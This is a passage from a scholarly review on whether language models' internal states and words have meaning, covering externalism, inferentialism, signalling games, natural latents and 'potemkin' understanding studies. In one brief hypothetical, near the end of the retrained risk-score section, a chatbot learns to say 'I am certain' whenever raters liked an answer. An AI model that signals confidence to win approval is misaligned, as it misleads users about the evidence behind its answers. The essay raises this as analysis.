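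Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is as local as it seems. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, so they may be only loosely related to the item. With 15 million items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to that size, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed roughly constant when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead.

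*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the fall at least partly to scale, because a larger collection brings the boundary of each neighbourhood closer to the item. That is true, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. The text and image models seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the items within them differently.

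Koepke and colleagues also found that in recent language models, alignment stopped rising with performance on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the upward trend continues in newer models if captions are clean and informative enough. They agree that alignment between text and image models remains well below alignment between models of the same kind.

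Perfect alignment would still not settle what the models represent. Landau and Keren object that kernels record only which inputs a model treats as similar, so they do not solve the disjunction problem. Suppose two image models have perfectly aligned kernels, and both group cows at night with horses. The kernels would align just as well whether both models are mistaken about the cows or both have a state that means *horse, or cow at night*. Landau and Keren suggest asking what the shared structure does for each model in a particular task, which is again the requirement of exploitation.

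### Content as a role in inference

According to conceptual role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. The clearest case is "and". Someone has the concept *and* if they infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". The concept doesn't also have to pick out an object in the world. The theory extends this to concepts such as *Texas*, whose role includes leading from *Dallas* to *Austin* and ruling out *is in Europe*.

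Piantadosi and Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from the relations among internal states, and a model can have suitable relations without any link to the objects that words refer to. On this view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to decide whether it has meanings, and pointing out that it only predicts words is not enough.

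This theory fits interpretability methods well. The swap of "Texas" for "California" features, for example, tested part of a conceptual role. Further tests could check whether the same swap changes the model's answers about neighbouring states. But the theory needs a way to distinguish inferences from associations. The "Texas" feature may also make "cowboy" more likely, and it would be odd if that were part of what the feature means. If every link counted, any further training would slightly change the content of every representation, and no two models would share a concept.

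### The octopus and the mirror

The best-known objection comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 story of an octopus, which Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander itself. Its replies may be good enough to pass for the other islander's, but it has never connected the word "coconut" with coconuts. If it knows only how the signals relate to each other, it seems to have no way of knowing what any of them are about.

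The octopus story is persuasive partly because it is hard to imagine an octopus that converses so well and is still so ignorant. A mirror image of our world, whose inhabitants use "left" for the side we call right, isolates the problem better. Their books could match ours word for word, and a model trained on their books could be identical to one trained on ours. Every state would have the same role in both models, yet "left" would refer to opposite sides in the two worlds. This is Newman's objection again, because a pattern of roles is also a structure, and it can fit more than one set of things.

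Defenders can accept this and hold that reference was never the part of meaning they claimed for models. That position is consistent, but it doesn't establish whether a state is about Texas, which is what most users want to know. Defenders can instead combine roles with something that connects the whole system to the world, such as causes or a history of selection. Roles would then help to distinguish contents that causes alone do not, such as *the bridge* and *the words "Golden Gate Bridge"*, because different things follow from each.

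### Commitments and entitlements

The philosopher Robert Brandom's version of inferentialism also ties meaning to inference, but it treats inference as a social practice. Someone who says that a bridge is closed commits herself to the claim that cars can't cross it. Others can ask what entitles her to say so, and they can hold her to account if cars are crossing. Brandom compares this practice to keeping score in a game, and holds that words get their meaning from their role in the practice.

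Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models don't take part in this practice. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for its consequences, and the output counts as a reason only if someone accepts it as one. On this view, a model that makes something up has produced fluent text without entitlement, and it is a mistake to call this a failure of reasoning. Better performance would not help, because a system can undertake a commitment only if it is in a position where others can sanction it, and no behavioural test can show that it is. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in that position.

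The argument is strongest when applied to assertion and responsibility. A company whose chatbot promises a refund can't pass the blame to the chatbot. The argument is much weaker as an objection to the claim that internal states have content. A rat's place cells have content on most theories, and nobody holds rats to commitments. An inferentialist can deny that rats have concepts in the full sense, but that dispute is about which sense of "concept" to use, and experiments on models can't resolve it.

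### Invented languages

Experiments can test the narrower claim that models follow only surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together. In ordinary text, the sensible continuation is usually also the statistically familiar one. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models rules for invented languages, described in English without sample answers. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without written-out reasoning, and collected 50 outputs for each rule.

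In one experiment, the prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some told the model to ignore the pairs and write an ordinary story, while others presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely repeated the prompt, both instructions should have had a similar effect. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the cleaned outputs.

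| Model | No list, ordinary story | List, ordinary story | List, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Llama, which had only pre-training, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts that contained the list. In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" to each main verb. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, their measured similarity fell for every model.

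The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. A harder version used mostly numbers and punctuation, with no characters shared between the prompt and the answer. Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen occasionally produced the exact answer.

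Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface co-occurrence can't explain these results. The translations support this conclusion particularly well, because the ending "-qw" had no established use as a tense marker. The prompt had to supply that role, and the better models then used the ending accordingly. The steep drop on the harder version shows that familiar symbols still helped a lot. However, none of these models was near the frontier by late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

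The results favour conceptual role theories over the view that models only reproduce familiar sequences. They don't show whether the models' symbols refer to anything in the world. An octopus that had learned English from the telegraph could pass all of these tests, because the correct answers depend only on how the symbols relate to each other.

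## What the words a model writes refer to

When a language model writes "Peano was Italian", readers take "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. They could be right even if nothing inside the model represents him, because words belong to a public language and can have meanings that a particular writer never gave them. Theories of what a model's internal states represent therefore don't settle what its words refer to.

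### Chains of use

Most work on this question starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone first gives a person a name, perhaps at a baptism, and others learn it and pass it on. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to the person first given the name. Kripke adds the condition that, on learning the name, she must intend to use it for the same person as those she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so his use starts a new chain.

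A speaker can refer to someone she knows almost nothing true about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Luke, who reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats this to others. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he has no other information about Peano.

This is a form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker. Hilary Putnam's best-known argument for it concerns Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

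### A theory built for a credit score

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) extends externalism to artificial systems. In its main example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, a program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network with 10 layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch it process her data, but this doesn't answer her question.

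The book's first claim is that external facts fix the content of such outputs. A short program might test whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number, and its code explains why its output is about primes. Nobody can read a neural network this way. Cappelen and Dever compare trying to do so to examining a banknote's chemistry to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on what people do with it. The comparison works well for a score on a bank's screen but less well for internal states such as the "Texas" features, whose effects on later layers are part of the evidence about their content. The book largely leaves such states for later work.

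Their second claim is that existing externalist theories are too human-centred. SmartCredit has never attended a baptism (the first naming of a thing) or pointed at anything, and it does not intend to use a term as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose removing the specifically human details from these theories while keeping enough structure to yield definite claims.

The theories can be revised in many ways, so the third claim is that we need a principle for choosing between the results. Cappelen and Dever prefer the theory of content that most increases the knowledge of the people interpreting the system. They adapt this principle from Timothy Williamson, who imagines a man, Alex, who thinks he can read character from faces. Alex looks at Bea and says that she has three traits, none of which she has. A stranger in New Zealand has all three. If we interpreted Alex so as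 to make most of his beliefs true, "she" would refer to the stranger. But he would not *know* that the stranger has those traits, whereas he does know that Bea is in front of him, so "she" refers to Bea. Cappelen and Dever replace the speaker's knowledge in Williamson's principle with the interpreter's, because people use these systems to learn things.

In their account of predicates, training takes the place of baptism. People label past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function penalises SmartCredit's network when its outputs differ from the labels. The output "high risk" expresses the property of being high risk because training scored the network's outputs against that property.

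The details can change which content the theory assigns. Suppose a borrower is high risk and the network gives this a probability of *p*. One common penalty, the Brier score, is then 2(1 − *p*)², and another, the log-loss score, is −log₁₀ *p*. If *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier score rises by less than 2%, from 1.960 to 1.996, while the log-loss score rises by 50%, from 2 to 3. Training with log loss therefore does more to discourage extreme errors. If SmartCredit's extreme errors mostly concern bitcoin speculators, one version of the theory could give its output the content *high risk*, and another the content *bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason*. The principle about knowledge is supposed to determine which is correct, and the answer may depend on how many speculators apply and whether the bank would lend to them anyway.

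For names, Cappelen and Dever use Gareth Evans's idea that a speaker keeps something like a file of information with each name, and that the file is about whoever is the dominant source of that information. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Years later a stranger settles there, and the villagers take him for Turnip. The name still refers to the youth at first, but it comes to refer to the stranger as he gradually becomes the dominant source of the villagers' information. Similarly, SmartCredit's output is about Lucie if she is the dominant source of the data it processed, even if some of the data belong to someone else. Joining the name to the predicate counts as saying something about Lucie because of its function in guiding action, an idea the book takes from teleosemantics.

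Mahant's review of *Making AI Intelligible*, which shares the book's title, describes the book's proposals as high-level observations about a framework, built on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human ones. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise more detailed objections in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They point out that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a language model has one vector for the name. Either the vector has no dominant source, or its dominant source is someone famous, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, and the model refers to him even when it tells another Muhammad his own credit score. They also argue that a model can't keep a file on anyone unless its vectors carry information about people, and that merely having a cause doesn't make something a representation.

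The objection about Muhammad applies only to the vector the model looks up at the start. Later activations depend on the context, so the relevant file could be the information about this particular customer. The objection about causes is harder to answer. Cappelen and Dever's principle identifies which reading would be most useful, but as Hattangadi and Schoubye note, a further argument is needed to show that the output has that meaning.

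### Inheriting reference

Mandelkern and Linzen think that ordinary externalism may already cover language models. They argue that a model's inputs are strings with histories that connect them to their referents, not bare strings of symbols. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence, perhaps a model trained on many texts about Peano can too. Koch (2025) develops a more strictly Kripkean version. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) summarises it, names and some related expressions inherit their reference from the training data through chains of use.

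*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) replies to Mandelkern and Linzen with two objections. The first is that each link in Kripke's chains depends on a speaker's intention to refer to whatever the previous speaker referred to, not just on a causal connection, and it is an open question whether language models have such intentions.

The second is that causal history is not specific enough to determine reference. Oxygen played a part in the history of the word "water" whenever H₂O did, so history alone can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who wouldn't call pure oxygen "water", isn't enough, because chemists use the word more loosely when they ask for a warm water bath than in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, and something has to determine which of these uses the rest of us defer to. Ostertag concludes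 that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have the right intentions, or if deference turns out not to be essential, but he doubts that either condition holds.

The oxygen problem also arises for human speakers, and it mainly concerns how "water" first came to refer to water. A model trained on English might inherit the reference that English speakers established, however they did it. The objection about intentions matters more here because it concerns how reference passes from one user to the next. Something has to connect a model's use of "Napoleon" to the chain of uses that leads back to the emperor rather than the one that leads back to the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention required must be very slight, such as a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have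 it.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye offer such an argument:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have attitudes of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Their case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They then argue more generally that any string of sounds or letters could mean indefinitely many things in different possible languages, so something must connect a speaker to one set of conventions.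 When Sita says something is in the boot, her intention determines whether she is speaking British English, in which she could mean part of a car, or Canadian English, in which she means footwear.

The intentions need not be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

These examples show that intentions can decide which of a word's existing meanings applies, but not that a word has no meaning when its producer has no intentions, because something else might decide. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, the question leaves only one sensible reading of "bat". Hattangadi and Schoubye nevertheless hold that there is no fact about what the word means in that answer. They also discuss a case in which Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and passes the report on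 without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They accept that her word then means whatever the first speaker meant. They consider this rare among people, but it might be the normal case for a language model. They could reply that Sita at least intends to defer to the first speaker. The argument would then depend on the second premise.

The first premise is more convincing when context doesn't help. Suppose a model writes, with no other text, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." There may be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. But this supports only the conclusion that some outputs are indeterminate.

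Hattangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. The program cuts text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network identifies its vectors as standing for words. The model learns only to predict tokens and chooses them partly at random. When Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she uses her beliefs about the subway, whereas the model has only information about which tokens go together.

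Some of these arguments are too hasty. The vector for "bat" is the same in every context only before the first layer, as with "Muhammad". A network whose design could also process proteins may still have states specific to language once it is trained on text. A model that chooses words partly at random could still have something definite to express, although contradictory answers to the same question are some evidence that it doesn't.

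The definition of an implicit intention also makes the second premise partly an experimental question, because it requires an internal state that has the right content and explains the choice of words. Swapping "Texas" for "California" features showed that a model's internal states can systematically explain its words. But the premise could still be true if those states represent only patterns of word use, so it depends on the disputed theories of internal content. Facts about tokens and sampling can't establish it on their own.

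Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's outputs could have derived meaning without any intentions, just as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the copier preserves a text whose author had intentions. They also argue that models are not sensitive to what sentences mean, because a community that used English sentences with completely different meanings would end up with the same model. An externalist can accept this, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can have the same beliefs and say the same sentences while their words refer to different liquids. The reply about copying is stronger, because most of a model's sentences are new and have no earlier author, although people also make new sentences from inherited words.

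### Why the outputs still inform

Hattangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how people can learn so much from a chatbot's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless. If an ant leaves a trail in the sand that by chance looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by can read it as if a competent speaker had written it, while knowing that no one did. People do the same with a chatbot's answers. They choose the reading that is likely to teach them the most, so they take "bat" to mean the animal when they have asked about flying mammals. Cappelen and Dever use almost the same principle to argue that the outputs do have meanings.

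The explanation accounts well for the impression of meaning, but it doesn't explain why the pretence works so reliably. Someone who believed whatever ants wrote would rarely learn anything. A chatbot's sentences about bats are often true when we read them as English because it learned from texts by people who used "bat" to talk about bats, which is the history externalists appeal to. This doesn't prove that the outputs have literal meaning, since tree rings also carry reliable information about a tree's age without being words for it. But it makes the difference between ersatz and inherited meaning smaller than the paper's title suggests. A practical difference remains, because if models assert nothing, their answers are not testimony, and our reasons for trusting them must be more like those for trusting an instrument.

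### Theories made for language

Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that philosophers should use theories of linguistic content to decide whether a model's words are meaningful. Most have instead asked whether the model's states meet the conditions for mental content. The meaning of an individual's words can depend on a language that already exists, so using words meaningfully may require less than having a meaningful mental state.

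In his later work, Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can recognise the person named and add new information about them. Consumers only take up information already in circulation, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle, but they still use the name in the full sense. Grindrod proposes that language models are always consumers. As part of his evidence that they have taken up the relevant information, he cites their ability to work out that the three names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" stand for a person, a place and an organisation. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the text after an ambiguous name might help settle which practice the name belongs to.

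Ruth Millikan's theory of language needs no such change, because she never required each meaningful use of a word to come with a particular mental state. On her account, a word gets its meaning from its history, in which people keep reproducing it because doing so serves both speakers and hearers, and an ant's trail means nothing because it has no such history. Grindrod holds that a language model's words continue this history, because training makes the model sensitive to why people used each word where they did. He thinks the words of a very simple program that picks each word based only on the previous one do not. Requiring this sensitivity may be too strict, since a photocopier lacks it and its copies are still meaningful. He leaves open how either theory would handle words such as "that", whose reference often depends on gestures or surroundings to which a model has little access.

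Rhee objects to the common picture of a word "hooking onto" an object. We can't inspect other people's mental images of Paris, so we judge that they are talking about the city from how they use the word. They distinguish the French capital from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, and draw suitable conclusions. Rhee calls this organised pattern of use a referential profile. Human profiles draw on perception, memory and emotion. A model's profile would be derivative, because people's dealings with the city shape what they write, and training on their texts shapes the model's parameters. Attention helps select the profile that fits the context, so that a question about the Louvre leads to Paris, France, rather than Paris, Texas.

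This fills a gap in the inheritance view, since a causal chain doesn't explain how a model distinguishes the two cities. But profiles are less suited to fixing reference. Luke still refers to Peano even though his profile for "Peano" consists of one false claim that fits Gödel better. Rhee accepts the externalist account of inheritance and intends profiles to extend it.

### A risk score that changes its target

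Cappelen and Dever describe a bank whose program learns to detect borrowers who will default. Its programmer then retrains it with feedback on how much money each verdict cost the bank. The program may now make more mistakes about who will default, but fewer expensive ones. Suppose the screen still shows "high risk", and clerks still take it to mean "likely to default".

For example, Lucie applies for a £1,000 loan and has a 30% chance of defaulting, while Omar applies for £200,000 and has a 5% chance. If defaulters repay nothing, the bank's expected loss is £300 on Lucie and £10,000 on Omar. The original program would flag Lucie, but the retrained one flags Omar, and a clerk tells him that he is likely to default.

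On Cappelen and Dever's account of predicates, retraining plausibly anchors "high risk" to costly default. If so, the output is true of Omar, and the clerk has misunderstood it. Their principle about knowledge seems to support this new reading too, since the old one would give the bank many false beliefs. But the clerk gains no knowledge from the new reading, because nobody has told him about it.

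If words inherit their reference, the output is false, because retraining doesn't change how lenders have used the phrase "high risk". Under Kripke's condition, the programmer's intentions also matter. If she meant to keep the lenders' sense, the label is wrong about Omar. If she privately gave the phrase a new sense, as the aardvark's owner did with "Napoleon", her use doesn't inherit the lenders' reference.

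Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument, extended to this program, implies that the program's output is neither true nor false, and that only the clerk has said something false. They could make an exception if the programmer typed the label herself, because her intentions could then give it a meaning, as Carson's intentions give meaning to a photocopy of her book.

Evans's distinction also supports the old meaning. The staff who see which borrowers repay are the producers in the practice, and the program is a consumer, so it can't easily change what the phrase refers to. On Millikan's theory, the meaning could shift gradually if the bank kept the label for years because it prevented large losses. Rhee would look at how people use and correct the phrase. If Omar protests that he has never missed a payment and the clerk treats this as a reason to doubt the verdict, they are using "high risk" to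 talk about default, but if the clerk answers that the loan is too large, the clerk has begun to use the phrase differently.

The words seem to keep their public meaning until the people who rely on them learn of the change. Otherwise the bank could make a false statement about Omar true by retraining a program without telling anyone. The clerks also need to know what the score now tracks, but that is separate from what the words mean. A chatbot could have the same problem. If raters rewarded "I am certain" whenever they liked an answer, the phrase would come to track what raters like, but readers would still be right to take it as a claim about the evidence.

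In the last version of the story, the programmer trains the system on the bank's overall financial health and lets it find its own patterns. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application, but the programmer doesn't know. She could relabel the earlier version "costly default", but she has no accurate label to put on the screen for this one.

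## Whether two agents share a concept

Suppose a bank clerk takes "high risk" to mean "likely to default", but the program that applies the label has been retrained to flag costly loans. The two use the same phrase for different concepts. They might still agree about most applicants, so the clerk could work with the program for years without noticing the difference. A speaker can therefore get the right reaction from a listener without getting the concept across, and this can happen even in the smallest model of communication.

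### Two states and two signals

The philosopher David Lewis described the model in his book *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain when the receiver chooses it.

Suppose a bridge is open or closed with equal probability, its keeper can show a green or a red lamp, and a driver can cross or turn back. The keeper and the driver each have four strategies, which makes 16 pairs. The table shows how often each pair succeeds.

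| Keeper | Cross on green only | Cross on red only | Always cross | Always turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green if open, red if closed | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Red if open, green if closed | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always green | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always red | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only two pairs succeed every time, and they give the lamps opposite meanings. The lamps and the rewards favour neither pair, so what red means depends on which pair the players have settled on. If the keeper follows one code and the driver follows the other, they fail every time, although each code works when both players follow it.

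Players can also get stuck with signals that carry no information. If the keeper always shows green and the driver always crosses, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the bridge were open 90% of the time, this pair would still succeed 90% of the time.

The game rewards only the driver's action, so even perfect success doesn't determine what the signal means. Red could mean that the bridge is closed, or simply "turn back". The driver might even think it means that there are police ahead. To convey the concept *closed*, the signal would have to put her in a state that has the same content as the keeper's and that she can use for other purposes, such as telling a friend not to walk across.

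### Agents that can talk about noise

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) explains that researchers who study how artificial agents develop a language mostly use the referential game. A sender communicates a target to a receiver, who must choose it from among distractors, and both get a reward if the receiver chooses correctly. The agents start without a shared code and develop one by trial and error.

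In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined what two neural networks had learned from such a game, which Lazaridou and colleagues had designed a year earlier. Both agents received the same two photographs, each encoded as a vector by a separate network that had already learned to classify objects. The photographs always showed different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender, which was also told which one was the target, sent one of 100 symbols to the receiver, which had to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver got different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so the agents could not rely on details of a particular picture.

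In the easier version of the game, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar each agent's vectors were for every pair of test images, and correlated these similarities between the agents. The correlation was 0.98, so the two agents had almost the same pattern of similarities. But the correlation between each agent's similarities and those of its input vectors was only 0.33. For example, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender. For a cabin and a telephone, it rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

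The researchers next replaced the images with random numbers. Agents trained on the easier game still succeeded 95% of the time, and agents trained on the harder one 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. For more than 99% of the random pairs, the sender's most probable symbol changed when the other item became the target. The symbols apparently worked like "the brighter one", which picks out different things in different pairs, rather than like "beaver", which names a kind of animal.

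Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents' representations do not capture conceptual properties at all, which is slightly too strong for the harder game. Agents trained on that game succeeded 83% of the time when each saw different new photographs, so they must have used something that pictures of the same kind tend to have in common. This need not have been anything like a concept of beavers, though. The experiment still establishes that success and close agreement between two agents are not enough to show that they share a human concept.

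Later studies changed the conditions of the game. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can win by turning low-level image content into a kind of code number. To find out what encourages agents to communicate about what the images show, it had the receiver pick the target from a batch of 128 images, and varied both the rules and the network that supplies the image vectors. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) objects that most earlier agents got their vectors from a fixed network, so the results reflected the input and not how the agents perceived it. It varied the agents' own visual processing instead. However, according to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies still do not check whether agents that coordinate also interpret their signals in the same way. The same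 doubt applies to a pair of models that learn to describe activations and rebuild them from the descriptions.

### When translation is guaranteed

The harder game should encourage concepts because two photographs of different beavers have little in common except that they show beavers. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns a similar idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. They make the same probabilistic predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

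Two conditions matter. Mediation requires Λ to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that they are independent once its value is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Redundancy requires each part to determine Λ by itself, so that no uncertainty about it remains:

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas comes close to being one. We can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk by studying a distant one.

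If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, his determines hers. By redundancy, both parts of the world contain the value of Alice's latent. By mediation, Bob's latent must account for all the information the two parts share, so it must include this value. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent must satisfy redundancy if every mediating latent Bob could choose determines it. Bob could choose *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself, since either one trivially accounts for the connection between the parts, so each part must determine Alice's latent, as redundancy requires.

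The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before the first flip, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows neither the bias nor any of the flips.

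Translation in this example works in only one direction. Someone who thinks in terms of exact biases can work out what "mostly heads" means, but someone who has only the concept *mostly heads* can't tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

Natural latents often do not exist. Suppose two weather stations, one western and one eastern, each report rain on half of all days and agree on three days out of four. No informative quantity can be determined with certainty from each report alone, so there is no exact natural latent. Alice may treat the western report as explaining why the two tend to agree, while Bob treats the eastern report that way. Their predictions are identical, yet knowing Bob's variable leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

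The guarantee also holds only if the agents make the same predictions about the two parts, agree on how to divide the world into those parts, and have latents that explain the whole connection between the parts. Nobody has shown that a person and a language model meet these conditions for bridges, let alone for honesty. Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarities that Huh and colleagues found between networks as evidence that modern networks largely converge, but the alignment scores are too modest to support that claim.

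Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee a shared concept. Bob may use all of *X*₁ as his latent, so if he memorises every coin flip, he counts as having a variable that determines the majority, even if he has never counted the heads. Alice's concept is then a function of his state, but he may have no reusable state for that concept. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agents still have to work out which words stand for which latents.

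### Correct definitions, wrong examples

People usually check whether someone has a concept by asking a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it might fail for models. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid. People misinterpret concepts in relatively few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and will also write faulty haikus. A small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore rule out every human misinterpretation. But a model might misinterpret the concept in a way that no person would, and it could then answer all the keystone questions correctly without having the concept. The paper calls this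 "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but completed a poem with words that did not rhyme and then recognised that they did not.

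The reported failure rate for classification was 0.55, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on these questions, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. In a second, automated test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, undoes the same scaling for this test, which lowers GPT-4o's rate from 0.46 to 0.23.

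Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken concept or an inconsistent one. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample and then, in a separate conversation, classified what it had written as one or the other. On the doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so they misjudged nearly a third of their own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. Inconsistency therefore explains some models' failures much better than others'. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself in this test but still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

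The study's main weakness is its comparison with people. Its argument requires that a person who gave the same definitions would not make the same mistakes, but Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of strange errors rather than scores from people who did the same tasks. Some of the tasks were hard, such as deciding whether comments on an internet forum showed a particular psychological bias, with expert judgments as the standard. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether a comment shows it, and people who know what a sonnet is sometimes write lines that don't scan.

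Later studies have found related gaps between stating knowledge and applying it. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using this information to predict or judge the characters' behaviour. The smallest gap among the models tested was 21 percentage points. The paper's interventions closed part of the gap, which suggests that some models had the relevant information but failed to use it.

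*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on decisions in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but acted correctly in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same proportion. The paper says that this closes the gap between description and action, but its own figures still show a gap in 14.8% of cases under those instructions, presumably because the correct descriptions and the correct actions did not always occur in the same cases. These are small or older models, so we can infer little from the results about how often the best current models fail. But the results do show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model will apply a concept as its users expect.

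### Robins, penguins and categories

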